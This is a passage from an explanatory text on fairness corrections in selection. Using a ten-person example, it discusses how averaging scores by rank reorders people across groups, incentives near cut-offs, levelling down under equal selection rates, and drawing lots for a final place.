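The methods that average scores at each rank never reverse the order of two people in the same group, though they can create ties. They do change the order of people in different groups. In the example, one person in each group originally scored 45. After full equalisation, the one in group A has 40 and the one in group B has 50. Retraining can change the order within groups too, because it changes how much each feature counts.

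Charpentier and colleagues warn that changes to calibration and ranking near a cut-off may create unexpected incentives. For example, if many applicants score a fraction of a point below the cut-off, they have a strong reason to look for ways to raise their scores slightly.

### Parity by lowering one group

In the ten-person example, every correction closes the gap by taking a place from group A, and nobody in group B gains one. This is levelling down, and it follows from the choice to select 40% of each group. If the organisation selected 60% of each group, group A would keep its three places and the person in group B who scored 45 would gain one, but the organisation would need six places instead of five.

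The relaxed version of Le Nhat and colleagues' method would select 40% here because it minimises the change in scores, which is 12.5 for selecting 40% and 15 for selecting 60%. That calculation leaves out what a place is worth to the people who gain or lose it. An organisation that cares about this should set the selection rate itself. If it has exactly five places, it could select the top two people in each group and draw lots for the fifth place between the person in group A who scored 55 and the person in group B who scored 45.
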